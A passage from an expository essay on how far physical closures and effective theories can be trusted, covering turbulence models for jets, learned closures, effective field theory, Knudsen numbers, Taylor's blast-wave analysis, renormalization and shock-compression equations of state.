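| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plane jet | 0.100–0.110 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.143 | 0.092–0.132 |
| Round jet | 0.086–0.095 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.169–0.356 |
| Mixing layer | 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.068–0.143 |
| Far wake | 0.365 | 0.255 | 0.257–0.260 | 0.339 | 0.209–0.494 |

The k-epsilon model matches the plane jet but makes the round jet spread 26 to 40% too fast. It also predicts that round jets spread faster than plane ones, when in fact they spread more slowly. Bardina and colleagues call this a classical anomaly of models tuned to mixing layers, plane jets and wakes. Adjusting the constants to fit round jets makes them wrong for plane ones. The problem with the k-omega results is that they depend on the value of ω the user chooses for the still air outside the jet, where there is hardly any turbulence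 to measure.

Applying the closure one level higher does not necessarily improve predictions. Stress-transport models solve equations for all six Reynolds stresses and approximate the triple products and other unknown terms in those equations. Clarkson University's *Successes of Stress Transport Closure Models* (2019) reports that they successfully predict secondary flows in ducts and flows along curved walls, but overestimate the spreading of round jets by about 50%.

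The steel in the bridge was easier to predict because each piece responded only to its own strain and temperature. The eddies at a given point in a jet formed upstream, and their effect depends on how the flow has stretched and turned them since. Two flows can therefore have similar local values of the velocity gradients, k and ε but different Reynolds stresses. Checking that these inputs are within their tested range would not reveal the error, because the closure omits the flow's history.

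### What symmetry and the second law rule out

Galilean invariance means that the same physical laws hold for observers moving at constant velocity relative to each other. It rules out a formula that makes the Reynolds stress proportional to the square of the mean velocity, U². An observer on a passing train would measure a different mean velocity but the same fluctuations, so the formula would give two values for the same stress. A closure can therefore depend on differences in velocity, such as gradients, but not on velocity relative to an arbitrary observer. Dimensional consistency also restricts the form of a closure. In the k-epsilon model, it makes the eddy viscosity proportional to k²/ε, but it doesn't determine the coefficient, 0.09.

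The choice narrows further if the relation must be the same whichever way the axes point. Dehtyriov and colleagues start from closures in which the stress pattern depends only on the local mean velocity gradients, scaled by the turbulence's own timescale. With the axes requirement, any such closure is a sum of ten known tensors (arrays built from those gradients), each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on at most five numbers. The coefficients can still be any functions of those numbers. The eddy-viscosity closure is the special case in which nine of the ten coefficients are zero.

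The Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model shows how much the data still matter. It is based on dimensional analysis, Galilean invariance and measurements of mixing layers, wakes and flow over flat plates. It predicts the spreading rate of a wake to within about 7%, but it overpredicts that of a round jet, which was not among those measurements, by a factor of nearly three.

The second law of thermodynamics adds restrictions of another kind. Coleman and Noll (1963), in *The thermodynamics of elastic materials with heat conduction and viscosity*, worked out how to derive them. They combined the energy balance with the rule that entropy production is never negative, and required the result to hold in every process the material could undergo. For a fluid with entropy s and free energy ψ per unit mass (the internal energy minus temperature times entropy), one term in the resulting inequality is

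−ρ (s + ∂ψ/∂T) dT/dt.

In any given state the fluid could be warming or cooling at any rate, so this term could make the total negative unless the bracket is zero. Hence s = −∂ψ/∂T, and a similar argument gives p = ρ² ∂ψ/∂ρ. Pressure and entropy both follow from ψ, so a modeller can't fit them separately, but the argument does not determine ψ itself.

For a simple viscous fluid, what then remains of the inequality is

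2μ S_ij S_ij / T + κ |∇T|² / T² ≥ 0,

where μ is the viscosity, S_ij the rate at which the fluid changes shape and κ the thermal conductivity. The fluid can change shape without a temperature gradient, and the reverse, so neither μ nor κ can be negative. Any positive values pass, whether they belong to air or honey. In *On the Derivation of Thermodynamic Restrictions for Materials with Internal State Variables*, Malmberg notes an objection to the method, which is that it assumes one can impose arbitrary forces and heat supplies throughout the inside of a body.

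This restriction does not fully apply to turbulence, because an eddy viscosity can be negative in places. In a channel with one rough and one smooth wall, the shear stress is zero at a different point from where the mean velocity peaks. Between those points the eddy viscosity would have to be negative, and the fluctuations return energy to the mean flow. This breaks no physical law, because the fluid's own viscosity is still positive and still turns motion into heat. A model that forbids negative eddy viscosity therefore excludes an energy transfer that occurs in real flows.

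A mean square cannot be negative, which also rules out some predictions. The k-epsilon model satisfies the symmetries and has the right units, but it can still predict a negative mean square in a strongly stretched flow. Its eddy-viscosity formula makes ⟨u₁′²⟩ equal to (2/3)k − 2ν_t ∂U₁/∂x₁. With C_μ = 0.09, this is negative when the flow stretches along direction 1 faster than about 3.7 ε/k.

### Learned closures on unfamiliar flows

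Researchers now train neural networks to supply closures. Dehtyriov and colleagues kept the averaged momentum equations and an algebraic formula for the Reynolds stresses, which assumes that the stresses adjust to the local strain faster than the mean flow changes. Their network adjusts only seven empirical coefficients in this system. They trained it by running the whole flow solver and comparing the resulting velocities with those from detailed simulations, so the network learned from the kind of imperfect flows it would be given in use.

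They fitted the network to flow through a square duct at two Reynolds numbers (the Reynolds number measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity) and used other duct flows to decide when to stop training. On held-out duct flows, the mean squared velocity error was 0.00356, compared with 0.00738 for the same closure with standard coefficients. They then applied the duct-trained network to flow over five shapes of periodic hill, which, unlike the duct flow, separates from the surface and reattaches. The average squared error fell from 0.00573 to 0.00124, so the typical velocity error fell by a factor of about two. On the shortest hill, however, the squared error rose from 0.00173 to 0.00301.

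In their most informative comparison, Dehtyriov and colleagues let a network of the same design add any force to the momentum equations, and trained it through the solver on the same duct data. It beat the standard closure on the ducts, with an error of 5.17, but its error on the hills was 48.7, more than eight times that of the standard closure. Training through the solver was therefore not enough to make a network accurate on the hills, and the derived formula seems to account for much of the successful transfer. A network that learned the ten tensor coefficients directly had the right symmetries, but when trained through the solver, it drifted towards solutions that made the solver unstable. They tested no jets, mixing layers, aerofoils or fully three-dimensional flows, so their results leave the round-jet problem open.

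McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *The Closure Challenge*, set up a common test with four hill flows, three duct flows and flow over a hump. By March 2026 the three entries had average velocity errors of 5.95%, 6.24% and 7.79% of the mean flow speed. Entrants may not train on the test cases but may train on similar hills and ducts, so these scores are better evidence of performance on variations of familiar flows than of performance in a new regime. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) tested four learned closures on the flow around blunt objects. They extrapolated worst to an ellipse, the held-out shape least like those used in training.

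### Tracing each closure to the answer

An engineer who has to use an imperfect closure can list every term it supplies and ask how strongly her quantity of interest depends on each. For the round jet, most of these dependences follow directly from the balances. Suppose the k-epsilon model predicts the right velocity profile but overestimates the spreading rate by 26 to 40%.

| Quantity of interest in a round jet | Dependence on S | Resulting error |
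| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum crossing each section | None | None |
| How velocity falls with distance (as 1/x) | None | None |
| Centreline velocity at a given distance | Proportional to 1/S | 21–28% too low |
| Volume of air crossing a given section | Proportional to S | 26–40% too high |

In a more complicated flow, she can change one closure at a time, by about the size of its errors in comparable tests, and run the model again. If the quantity she needs to predict changes by more than is acceptable for the decision, she needs better evidence for that closure in those conditions. Even small errors can matter. Dehtyriov and colleagues cite earlier work on flows through ducts and over hills in which errors of 0.5% in the prescribed Reynolds stresses led to velocity errors of around 10%.

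She should vary the form of the closure as well as its constants. In a square duct, turbulence drives a weak circulation across the main flow. The simple eddy-viscosity closure makes this circulation exactly zero for any ν_t, so varying C_μ alone would wrongly suggest that the circulation does not depend on the closure. A closure that predicts the stresses more accurately may not predict the quantity she needs more accurately. In the tests on blunt objects, the closure that predicted the stresses most accurately was worse at predicting drag on new shapes than one trained to predict the force on the mean flow.

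Even the range of predictions from several closures may not include the true value. All four models that Bardina and colleagues tested overestimate the spreading of the round jet, so an engineer who took the range of their predictions as her uncertainty would have missed the measured value.

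## Judging whether unknown microscopic detail matters

Every closure replaces fine detail with a formula and a few measured numbers. The viscosity of water summarizes the effect of molecular collisions, and engineers can rely on it in pipes that nobody has tested, whereas the k-epsilon model's eddy viscosity failed when the jet was round. Size explains much of the difference. Water molecules are far smaller than any ordinary pipe, but the largest eddies in a jet are nearly as wide as the jet itself.

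An effective theory is valid at one scale and represents finer detail through a few measured parameters. It works best when the detail is much finer than the scale of the prediction, and the size of this gap also gives an estimate of the error.

### Expanding in a ratio of scales

Suppose the fine detail has a typical length ℓ and the system has a much larger length L. Their ratio, δ = ℓ/L, is then a small number, and a predicted quantity X can often be written as

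X = X₀ (1 + c₁δ + c₂δ² + …).

The coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on contain the effects of the microscopic detail. If they are neither very large nor very small, each term is roughly δ times the one before it. Keeping the terms up to δⁿ therefore leaves an error of order δⁿ⁺¹, as *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) explains, so a physicist can decide how many terms to keep before calculating anything. *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (2015) adds that the first omitted term is a good estimate of the error only when δ is small enough.

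Fermi's theory of beta decay is a standard example. Fermi treated the decay as if all the particles met at a single point. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the force over a very short distance. If k is the momentum it carries and M is its mass, both in units of energy, its contribution is proportional to

1/(M² − k²) = (1/M²)(1 + k²/M² + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term and neglects terms of order k²/M², as *Quantum Computation of Scattering in Scalar Quantum Field Theories* (2011) notes. In the decay that Ellis and Wooster studied, k is around 1 million electronvolts and M is 80 billion, so the first omitted term is about 2 parts in 10 billion. Fermi could make good predictions without knowing that the W boson existed because the measured strength of the force already included the factor 1/M². The theory fails at energies near 80 billion electronvolts,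 where the omitted terms are as large as the first one.

The ideal-gas law is also the first term of an expansion. A suitable δ for nitrogen is the average number of molecules in a cube as wide as one molecule. It is about 0.001 at 1 bar, 0.11 at 100 bar and 0.56 at 1,000 bar. The law fitted the engineer's tests so well only because attraction and repulsion nearly cancel at 300 K, which makes c₁ unusually small. By extrapolating her small error linearly, she used the first omitted term as her error estimate, and that estimate was far too small. δ would have been a better guide than her close fit, because the later terms can't safely be ignored when δ is 0.56.

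### Where air stops behaving as a fluid

The equations for a moving gas treat it as continuous, although it consists of molecules. The relevant ratio is the Knudsen number (Kn), the average distance a molecule travels between collisions (the mean free path) divided by the size of the pipe or object. Van Bramer (1998) calculates a mean free path of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ metres for air at sea-level pressure and 25 °C. In a pipe 1 cm wide, Kn is therefore about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

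At an altitude of 100 km, air has about two million times fewer molecules per cubic metre than at sea level. The same formula gives a mean free path of about 15 cm, so Kn is about 0.15 for a craft 1 m across. At 90 km the mean free path is about 2 cm, according to *On the force of vertical winds in the upper atmosphere* (2020). Kn is then about 0.02 for the craft, but over 10,000 for a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across.

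| Case | Mean free path | Kn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm pipe at sea level | 0.00007 mm | 0.000007 |
| 1 m craft at 90 km | 2 cm | 0.02 |
| 1 m craft at 100 km | 15 cm | 0.15 |

Physicists can derive the fluid equations by starting from the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many molecules have each velocity at each place, and expanding its solution in powers of Kn. The leading terms give the Euler equations, which have no viscosity or heat conduction. The next terms give the Navier–Stokes equations, including the stress and heat-flow laws that supplied the nine missing relations for a moving gas. Molecular detail affects these equations only through the values of the viscosity and the conductivity. The effects they leave out should be on the order of one part in 100,000 in the pipe, but could easily be 15% or more for the craft at 100 km.

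Sources disagree about where the fluid equations stop being reliable. *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (2022) puts the limit at Kn = 0.001. Above that, gas slips along surfaces, and between 0.1 and 10 it can't be adequately described as either a fluid or a set of independent molecules. *Physics of Meteor Generated Shock Waves in the Earth's Atmosphere* (2018) puts the limit at 0.01. The disagreement matters for the craft at 80 km, because its Kn of about 0.005 lies between the two limits. It doesn't affect the pipe or the craft at 100 km.

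A meteor that vaporizes quickly can surround itself with gas 100 times denser than the air, which shortens the mean free path by the same factor. The object's size can also be the wrong length to compare with the mean free path. *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* describes a local version of the check, which multiplies the mean free path at each point by the fractional change per unit distance in density or another property. One criterion is that the fluid equations shouldn't be used where the result exceeds 0.05. Like the check on strain in the bridge, this check uses the conditions at each point in the material. A strong shock wave fails it even at sea level, because the gas changes greatly within a few mean free paths.

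### Taylor's blast wave

A theory that fails inside a shock wave can still predict how the shock moves. In 1941 the British government asked the physicist Geoffrey Taylor what mechanical effects a nuclear explosion would have. He treated the shock as a surface with no thickness and required mass, momentum and energy to balance across it, so he did not need to know what happened inside.

Taylor, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* (published in 1950), derived the radius R of the shock at time t. It depends on the energy E of the explosion, the density ρ of the surrounding air and a number γ, the ratio of air's specific heats. γ comes from the equation of state and determines how much pressure a given amount of heat produces. The only length one can make from E, ρ and t is (Et²/ρ)^(1/5), so R must be proportional to it, and

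E = K ρR⁵/t²,

where K depends only on γ.

Taylor could check this against the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. In the photographs he used, the fireball had a radius of 130 m after 0.025 seconds. With K = 1 and air at 1.2 kg per cubic metre, E is 1.2 × 130⁵ / 0.025² = 7.1 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to 17 kilotons of TNT. A radius of 140 m would give 1.0 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 25 kilotons. Because E is proportional to the fifth power of the radius, an 8% increase in the radius raises the energy by 45%.

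*Explosion analysis from images* (Díaz, 2020) points out that a single photograph cannot show whether the formula is right. Taylor checked it with a series of photographs and found that R⁵/t² stayed nearly constant as the radius grew from 20 to 185 m. In the earliest photograph, at 11 m, the ratio was about a quarter of its later value. The fireball had swept up only about seven tonnes of air by then, so the mass of the bomb and its tower probably still mattered.

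Díaz also notes that K is close to 1 only by coincidence. Taylor's values depend strongly on γ:

| γ | K | Energy (kilotons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.20 | 1.727 | 34.0 |
| 1.30 | 1.167 | 22.9 |
| 1.40 | 0.856 | 16.8 |
| 1.667 | 0.487 | 9.5 |

The fireball's radius grows as t^(2/5) for any constant γ, but Taylor's energy estimate varies by more than a factor of three across the values of γ in his table. He preferred 16.8 kilotons, using the value of γ for air at room temperature. Very hot air has a lower γ, but he thought that radiation roughly cancelled this effect. Ignoring radiation gave him 23.7 kilotons. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, analysed debris from the explosion and got 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. This is closer to Taylor's 23.7, though his preferred figure strictly covered only the energy that had not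 radiated out of the fireball.

The formula works only if the bomb's size and mass, the time it took to release its energy, and the pressure of the surrounding air are all negligible. Baty and Ramsey (2021) show in *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* that the result follows from a symmetry. If all lengths are multiplied by a, all times by a^(5/2) and all pressures by 1/a³, with velocities changing to match, the solution still satisfies the same equations for the same energy and air density. The pressure of the surrounding air is fixed, so it breaks this symmetry. Taylor expected his analysis to lose accuracy when the peak pressure fell to about 10 atmospheres, which by his formula happened at a radius of about 220 m. The prediction therefore holds from roughly 20 m, where the bomb itself no longer matters, to 220 m, where the pressure of the surrounding air becomes significant.

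### Why most microscopic parameters drop out

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) examined how microscopic parameters lose their influence on coarse predictions. They measured this with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how easily observations can distinguish a model from one with slightly different parameters. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and the smaller its eigenvalue, the less that combination affects the observations.

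Their simplest model has particles hopping along a line. At each step a particle stays put or moves up to three sites either way, with probabilities set by seven parameters. After one step, all seven can be estimated equally well from the particles' positions. After many steps, the positions depend mainly on the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift and how fast they spread. These three quantities appear in the ordinary diffusion equation. Other combinations of the parameters have less and less effect as the number of steps grows.

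Suppose the first rule gives each of the seven moves a probability of 1/7, while the second forbids moves of exactly two sites and gives each of the other five a probability of 1/5. After one step, finding a particle two sites from its start rules out the second rule. But both rules have zero average drift and a variance of 4 per step, so after 100 steps they give nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites. The heights at the centre differ by only about 0.04%.

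The probabilities of rare outcomes still depend on the details. The chance that a particle moves three sites to the right every time, ending up 300 sites away, is (1/7)¹⁰⁰ under one rule and (1/5)¹⁰⁰ under the other, a difference of a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁴. A detail that is irrelevant to one quantity can therefore have a large effect on another in the same system.

Machta and colleagues list models from several fields, including a neural network, in which a few combinations of parameters likewise matter far more than the rest. (*Invariance before structure* (2026) applies the idea to the similar representations that different networks learn.) Many such models have no clear gap between the microscopic scale and the observed one, so the systematic methods physicists use to simplify models don't work on them. A combination that is unimportant for the observations included in the calculation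 may also matter for other observations, so anyone predicting a different quantity has to check its sensitivity separately.

### Renormalization and universality

Microscopic detail can also stop mattering when fluctuations occur at every scale, as they do near a critical point. Heating a liquid and its vapour together under pressure brings their densities closer until, at a critical temperature T_c, the two are indistinguishable. A uniaxial magnet, whose atomic spins (magnetic directions) point only up or down along one axis, similarly loses its magnetization at a critical temperature.

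Just below the critical temperature T_c, the density difference between liquid and gas and the magnetization of a magnet are both proportional to (T_c − T)^β. The critical exponent β is about 0.33 for both, although the forces between fluid molecules have little in common with those between spins. Theories that ignore fluctuations give 0.5. The matching exponents are among the best evidence for universality, which means that different microscopic systems have the same large-scale behaviour.

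Renormalization accounts for the agreement by repeatedly removing detail. The Ising model is a simple description of a magnet in which each spin is +1 or −1 and neighbours tend to agree. In a one-dimensional chain, let K be the strength of this tendency relative to the temperature. Adding up the probabilities over both values of every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

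tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If K starts at 1, tanh K falls from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01 in four steps. Chains with different starting strengths all approach a state in which distant spins are independent, so a chain has no critical point above absolute zero.

In two or three dimensions the procedure is harder, because removing spins creates new interactions between the remaining ones. It has four steps.

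1. List the strengths of all the interactions the symmetry allows, such as those between neighbours, more distant pairs and groups of four.
2. Average over detail smaller than some multiple b of the grid spacing, and find the interactions that give the remaining spins the same statistics.
3. Shrink all lengths by b, so that the new grid has the same spacing as the old one.
4. Repeat, and see which combinations of interactions grow and which shrink.

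At a fixed point, the interactions stop changing. Combinations of interactions that shrink near it are called irrelevant, and systems that differ only in those combinations approach the same fixed point. These systems form a universality class. A system's class usually depends on its number of dimensions, its symmetry and the range of its forces. A fluid can belong to the same class as the magnet, with small dense regions treated as "up" and thin ones as "down".

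The exponents follow from how the relevant combinations grow. Let x be the fractional distance from the critical temperature, and ξ the distance over which spins are correlated. One round of the procedure divides ξ by b and multiplies x by b^y, where y depends only on the fixed point. Therefore

ξ(x) = b ξ(b^y x).

Choosing b = x^(−1/y) makes the last bracket equal to 1, so ξ is proportional to x^(−1/y). The atomic details affect the constant in front but not the exponent.

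Machta and colleagues tested this loss of detail in a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters. As they observed fewer of its spins, only two combinations of the parameters kept most of their influence. These correspond to the applied magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature.

Universality does not help predict some quantities, such as the critical temperature. This is 374 °C for water and −147 °C for nitrogen, and it has to be measured or calculated from the molecular forces. A system can also change universality class. According to *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), an Ising model with three possible values per spin can belong to the class of the ordinary two-valued model or to that of a model with three equivalent states, depending on its interactions.

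### Whether universality explains anything

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that renormalization explains why fluids and magnets have the same exponents, by showing why the differences between them are irrelevant. Without such an explanation, calling them "universal" might only restate that their exponents agree. On his view, a minimal model such as the Ising model can explain a fluid's behaviour without accurately describing its molecules. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) supports this from a physicist's perspective, arguing that a minimal model gives accurate numbers for a transition because it belongs to the same universality class as the real system.

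Batterman also holds that the explanation requires mathematical infinities, though not infinitely large objects. True critical behaviour, with an infinite ξ, occurs only in an infinite system, but every real magnet is finite. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* challenges his position and sketches how to determine the fixed points. In a 1 cm magnet, ξ reaches the size of the sample only within about one part in a trillion of the critical temperature, so the infinite model is an excellent approximation outside that range.

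Renormalization identifies conditions that researchers can check in an untested fluid before measuring its exponents. If universality were only a list of matching exponents, extending it to that fluid would be ordinary induction. Renormalization therefore has predictive value even if the fixed point explains nothing beyond the features the systems share, namely their dimensions, symmetry and short-range forces.

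### What the decoupling theorem assumes

In particle physics, Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that heavy particles often have little effect at low energies. Under their assumptions, a heavy particle of mass M affects light ones in only two ways. It changes the light theory's parameters, which experimenters measure anyway, and it adds corrections that shrink as inverse powers of M. According to *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms*, this separation between high and low energies let physicists discover the quantum theory of electricity and light without knowing the larger theory that contains it.

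*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) lists three conditions. The full theory must be renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measured parameters suffice to make its predictions finite. The light and heavy masses must be well separated, and the process must involve energies far below the heavy mass. *Lattice determinations of the strong coupling* (2021) explains that the proof also relies on perturbation theory, which expands in the strength of the interactions. *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) adds that it must be possible to increase the heavy mass while keeping the interaction strengths constant.

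The top quark does not meet this last requirement. Its mass comes from its interaction with the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark would interact more strongly. It is also the partner of the bottom quark, and removing it while keeping the bottom quark breaks the structure of the theory. *Indirect CP-Violation* therefore treats it as a case where decoupling fails. Removing the W boson leaves Fermi's theory, which is not renormalizable. Fermi's theory still works well at low energies, but each higher level of accuracy requires more measured parameters.

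### When small-scale detail decides the result

Decoupling lets physicists make predictions once they have measured the parameters of the light theory, but it does not guarantee that they can calculate those parameters from a deeper theory. The best-known case is the mass of the Higgs boson. A heavy particle of mass M that interacts with the Higgs can change the square of the Higgs mass by an amount proportional to M². To derive the Higgs mass, physicists would then need to know the short-distance physics extremely precisely. *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (2024) notes that the decoupling theorem, as originally stated, does not cover this correction.

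Other systems, such as turbulence, have no gap between scales to exploit. In a layer of sliding sand ten grains deep, the ratio of grain size to depth is already 0.1. *On the role of the Knudsen layer in rapid granular flows* notes that researchers have paid less attention to granular flows without a clear separation of scales. Adding terms to the expansion may not help, because each new term can be as large as the previous one.

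A few tiny cracks barely change the stiffness of a steel beam, because stiffness is an average over all the beam's material. But a crack concentrates stress at its tip, where the load on the whole beam can break the bonds between individual atoms. Alan Griffith showed in 1921 that the stress needed to break a brittle material is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so making a crack four times as long halves that stress. Two beams with the same measured stiffness can therefore break at very different loads. A designer who needs the breaking load has to find the most dangerous crack, or assume that one exists just below the size an inspection can detect.

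## Extending an equation of state to extreme pressure and temperature

The engineer with the cylinder could look up the density of nitrogen at pressures up to 22,000 bar. Inside giant planets, pressures reach tens of millions of bar and temperatures reach about 10,000 K, according to *First-Principles Equation of State Database for Warm Dense Matter Computation* (Militzer, González-Cataldo and colleagues, 2020). Programs that simulate planets, fusion capsules or nuclear weapons take pressure and energy from tables indexed by density and temperature. Experiments cover only a small part of most of these tables, so physicists have to extend the equation of state into the rest.

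Vorberger, Graziani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* that an equation of state can be calculated by expanding in a small ratio at very low and very high densities. These expansions diverge at the densities in between, where the ratios are not small. The average distance between particles there is about the radius of a hydrogen atom, and the electrical energy of neighbouring particles is typically 1 to 50 times their kinetic energy. Physicists call this state warm dense matter.

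### Pressure from two speeds

Shock experiments don't need the missing theory, because pressure, density and energy can be calculated from two speeds using conservation laws alone. Suppose a piston hits the end of an aluminium block and keeps moving at a steady speed u_p. A shock runs ahead of it at a higher speed u_s, and all the metal between the shock and the piston moves at u_p, called the particle speed. The three balances below are for one square metre of the shock during one second.

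1. **Mass:** The shock sweeps through a length u_s of metal at the original density ρ₀ and leaves it squeezed into a length u_s − u_p. Therefore ρ₀u_s = ρ(u_s − u_p).
2. **Momentum:** A mass ρ₀u_s goes from rest to speed u_p, and the pressure difference across the shock supplies the force. Therefore P − P₀ = ρ₀u_s u_p.
3. **Energy:** The piston does work Pu_p, which becomes kinetic and internal energy. Combining this with the other two balances gives E − E₀ = ½(P + P₀)(1/ρ₀ − 1/ρ), where E is the internal energy per unit mass.

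Aluminium has an initial density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cc). If the shock speed is 12.05 km/s and the particle speed, u_p, is 5 km/s, the pressure is 2,700 × 12,050 × 5,000 = 1.63 × 10¹¹ pascals, or 163 gigapascals (GPa). One GPa is 10,000 bar. The density rises to 2.7 × 12.05/(12.05 − 5) = 4.6 g/cc. The starting pressure is negligible, so the internal energy rises by ½u_p², or 12.5 megajoules per kilogram, about three times what the same mass of TNT releases.

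These equations, the Rankine–Hugoniot relations, hold for any material. According to *Test of a theoretical equation of state for elemental solids and liquids* (Chisolm, Crockett and Wallace, 2018), the shock must be steady, the material must be in thermal equilibrium before and after it, and a solid's resistance to changing shape must be negligible. As with Taylor's blast wave, the equations can be used without knowing what happens inside the shock.

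However, the relations do not give the temperature, and each experiment provides only one point. Repeating the experiment with stronger and weaker shocks traces the Hugoniot, the curve of all states that a single shock can reach from the same starting state. The Hugoniot is only one line across the plane of densities and temperatures that a table covers.

The particle speed is often hard to measure directly. In *Theoretical and experimental investigation of the equation of state of boron plasmas*, Zhang, Militzer and colleagues (2018) used 176 beams of the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, to drive a shock through diamond into boron. They measured the shock speeds by timing the shock through samples of known thickness. Diamond and boron stay in contact, so they must have the same pressure and particle speed where they meet. The team took the behaviour of diamond from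 an existing table and found the one particle speed consistent with both materials.

Zhang and colleagues got a shock speed of 58.71 km/s and a particle speed of 41.35 km/s. With a starting density of 2.31 g/cc, the mass and momentum balances give a pressure of 5,608 ± 118 GPa and a density of 7.81 ± 0.47 g/cc. The pressure is uncertain by 2% but the density by 6%, because the density depends on the small difference between the two speeds. A 1% error in the particle speed alone would change the density by 2.4%. The diamond table comes from a model based on the same two kinds of simulation that they used to predict the behaviour of boron, so their measurement is not wholly independent of the theory it tests.

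### The fourfold limit and how materials exceed it

Making a shock stronger raises the pressure without limit, but the density soon stops rising much. In an ideal gas of single atoms, all the internal energy is motion, and E = 3P/(2ρ). In a very strong shock, P₀ and E₀ are negligible, so the energy balance becomes

3P/(2ρ) = ½P(1/ρ₀ − 1/ρ).

The pressure cancels, leaving ρ = 4ρ₀. No single shock, however strong, can compress such a gas more than fourfold, because the shock also heats it and the hot gas resists further compression.

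Real materials can exceed this limit because some of the energy goes into pulling electrons away from nuclei instead of into motion. Pain (2018), in *Equation-of-state model for shock compression of hot dense matter*, gives a formula for a solid that starts at zero pressure:

ρ/ρ₀ = 4 + 3/(1 + 2ΔK/ΔU),

where ΔK is the rise in kinetic energy and ΔU the rise in potential energy. If the potential energy doesn't change, the compression is four. Removing electrons raises the potential energy, so the compression goes up, though it stays below seven as long as the kinetic energy also rises.

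Each shell of electrons around a nucleus takes a different amount of energy to empty. While a shock is emptying a shell, the material compresses easily. The freed electrons then add their own pressure and stiffen it again. Aluminium's Hugoniot therefore has two bulges, one for each of its inner shells. Pain calculates a maximum compression of 4.90 for aluminium, and Militzer and colleagues get 5.32 for helium, at 370 GPa and 151,000 K.

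Once all the electrons are free, the compression falls back towards four. At higher temperatures, above about 5 million K in helium, radiation pressure also becomes significant. Radiation has an energy of 3P/ρ per unit mass, twice that of the gas at the same pressure, and putting this into the energy balance gives a compression limit of seven. The conservation laws are the same in every case, and the limit changes only because energy and pressure are related differently.

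### One free energy for pressure and energy

To fill the rest of the table, physicists need pressure and energy at every density and temperature. Fitting a separate surface to each would be simple, but both follow from the free energy F, which Coleman and Noll called ψ. The usual construction adds three parts,

F(ρ, T) = F_cold(ρ) + F_ion(ρ, T) + F_electron(ρ, T).

The cold part is the energy of the compressed material at absolute zero. The ionic part comes from the motion of the nuclei, and the electronic part from electrons that heat has excited. Pressure and energy are then

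P = ρ² ∂F/∂ρ and E = F − T ∂F/∂T.

This links them in a way that can be checked. Let V be the volume per unit mass, so that P = −∂F/∂V, and let C_V be the heat needed to warm the material by one degree at fixed volume, which equals −T ∂²F/∂T². The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so

∂C_V/∂V = T ∂²P/∂T².

The left side comes from the energy table and the right side from the pressure table.

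Pek, Lee and colleagues applied this check to carbon dioxide in *Physics-Constrained Modeling and Inference of the Equation of State for Dissociative Materials* (October 2026). They first smoothed the energies and pressures in an existing table separately. The two sides of the equation then disagreed in bands between 300 and 3,000 K, by tens of percent of their typical size and by as much as 100%. When they instead derived energy and pressure from one free energy, the disagreement was negligible. The check is strict because it uses second derivatives, which magnify small ripples in a fit.

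A table can be consistent and still be inaccurate. The ideal-gas law passes the same check exactly, yet it was wrong by a factor of two in the cylinder. A shared free energy also does not determine the quantities used to construct it. Hot, dense carbon dioxide breaks into smaller molecules and atoms, so Pek and colleagues had to infer both its changing average molar mass and its Debye temperature, a measure of how stiffly the atoms vibrate. Because a change in one can offset a change in the other, they needed extra assumptions, such as upper and lower bounds on the molar mass, to separate them.

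Inconsistency in an equation of state for hydrogen can matter a great deal, however. Convection mixes the interior of a planet like Jupiter, so modellers find the temperature at each depth by following a line of constant entropy inward from the surface. Xie, Howard and Mazzola (2025), in *Accurate and thermodynamically consistent hydrogen equation of state for planetary modeling*, examined a widely used table that joins simulations at high density to a chemical model at low density. They added up the changes in F/T around small closed loops in the table. Each total should be zero, since the loop ends where it began, but the totals near the join were far from zero. The entropy at high density therefore depended on the path through the table used to calculate it, and the researchers identified an error of about 10% in that entropy.

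To fix this, they calculated the free energy separately in each region and then interpolated it across the gap. The interpolation was smooth only after they subtracted a small constant, 0.0057 megajoules per kilogram per kelvin, from the chemical model's entropy. This constant is the contribution of the protons' spins, which the chemical model includes and the simulations leave out. Models of Jupiter based on the new table have a cooler deep interior than those based on the old one, which makes it more likely that helium separates from the hydrogen there and falls as rain.

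### Known limits and the simulations between them

At very high density ρ, theorists can use the Thomas–Fermi model, which treats the electrons around each nucleus as a smooth gas and ignores their shells. Compression raises the electrons' kinetic energy in proportion to ρ^(2/3) but their electrical energy only in proportion to ρ^(1/3). The electrical energy therefore matters relatively less as density rises, and the model becomes exact in the limit of infinite density.

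The Thomas–Fermi model improves only slowly as pressure rises, though. The pressure of a dense electron gas grows as ρ^(5/3), so the ratio of electrical to kinetic energy falls only as P^(−1/5), and raising the pressure tenfold reduces it by little more than a third. This may be one reason why physicists disagree about where the model becomes reliable. Chisolm and colleagues report that the threshold for a refined version, Thomas–Fermi–Dirac, is conventionally thought to be about 1,000 GPa. They also cite a calculation in which the basic model still deviates noticeably up to at least 10,000 GPa, and they regard the question as open.

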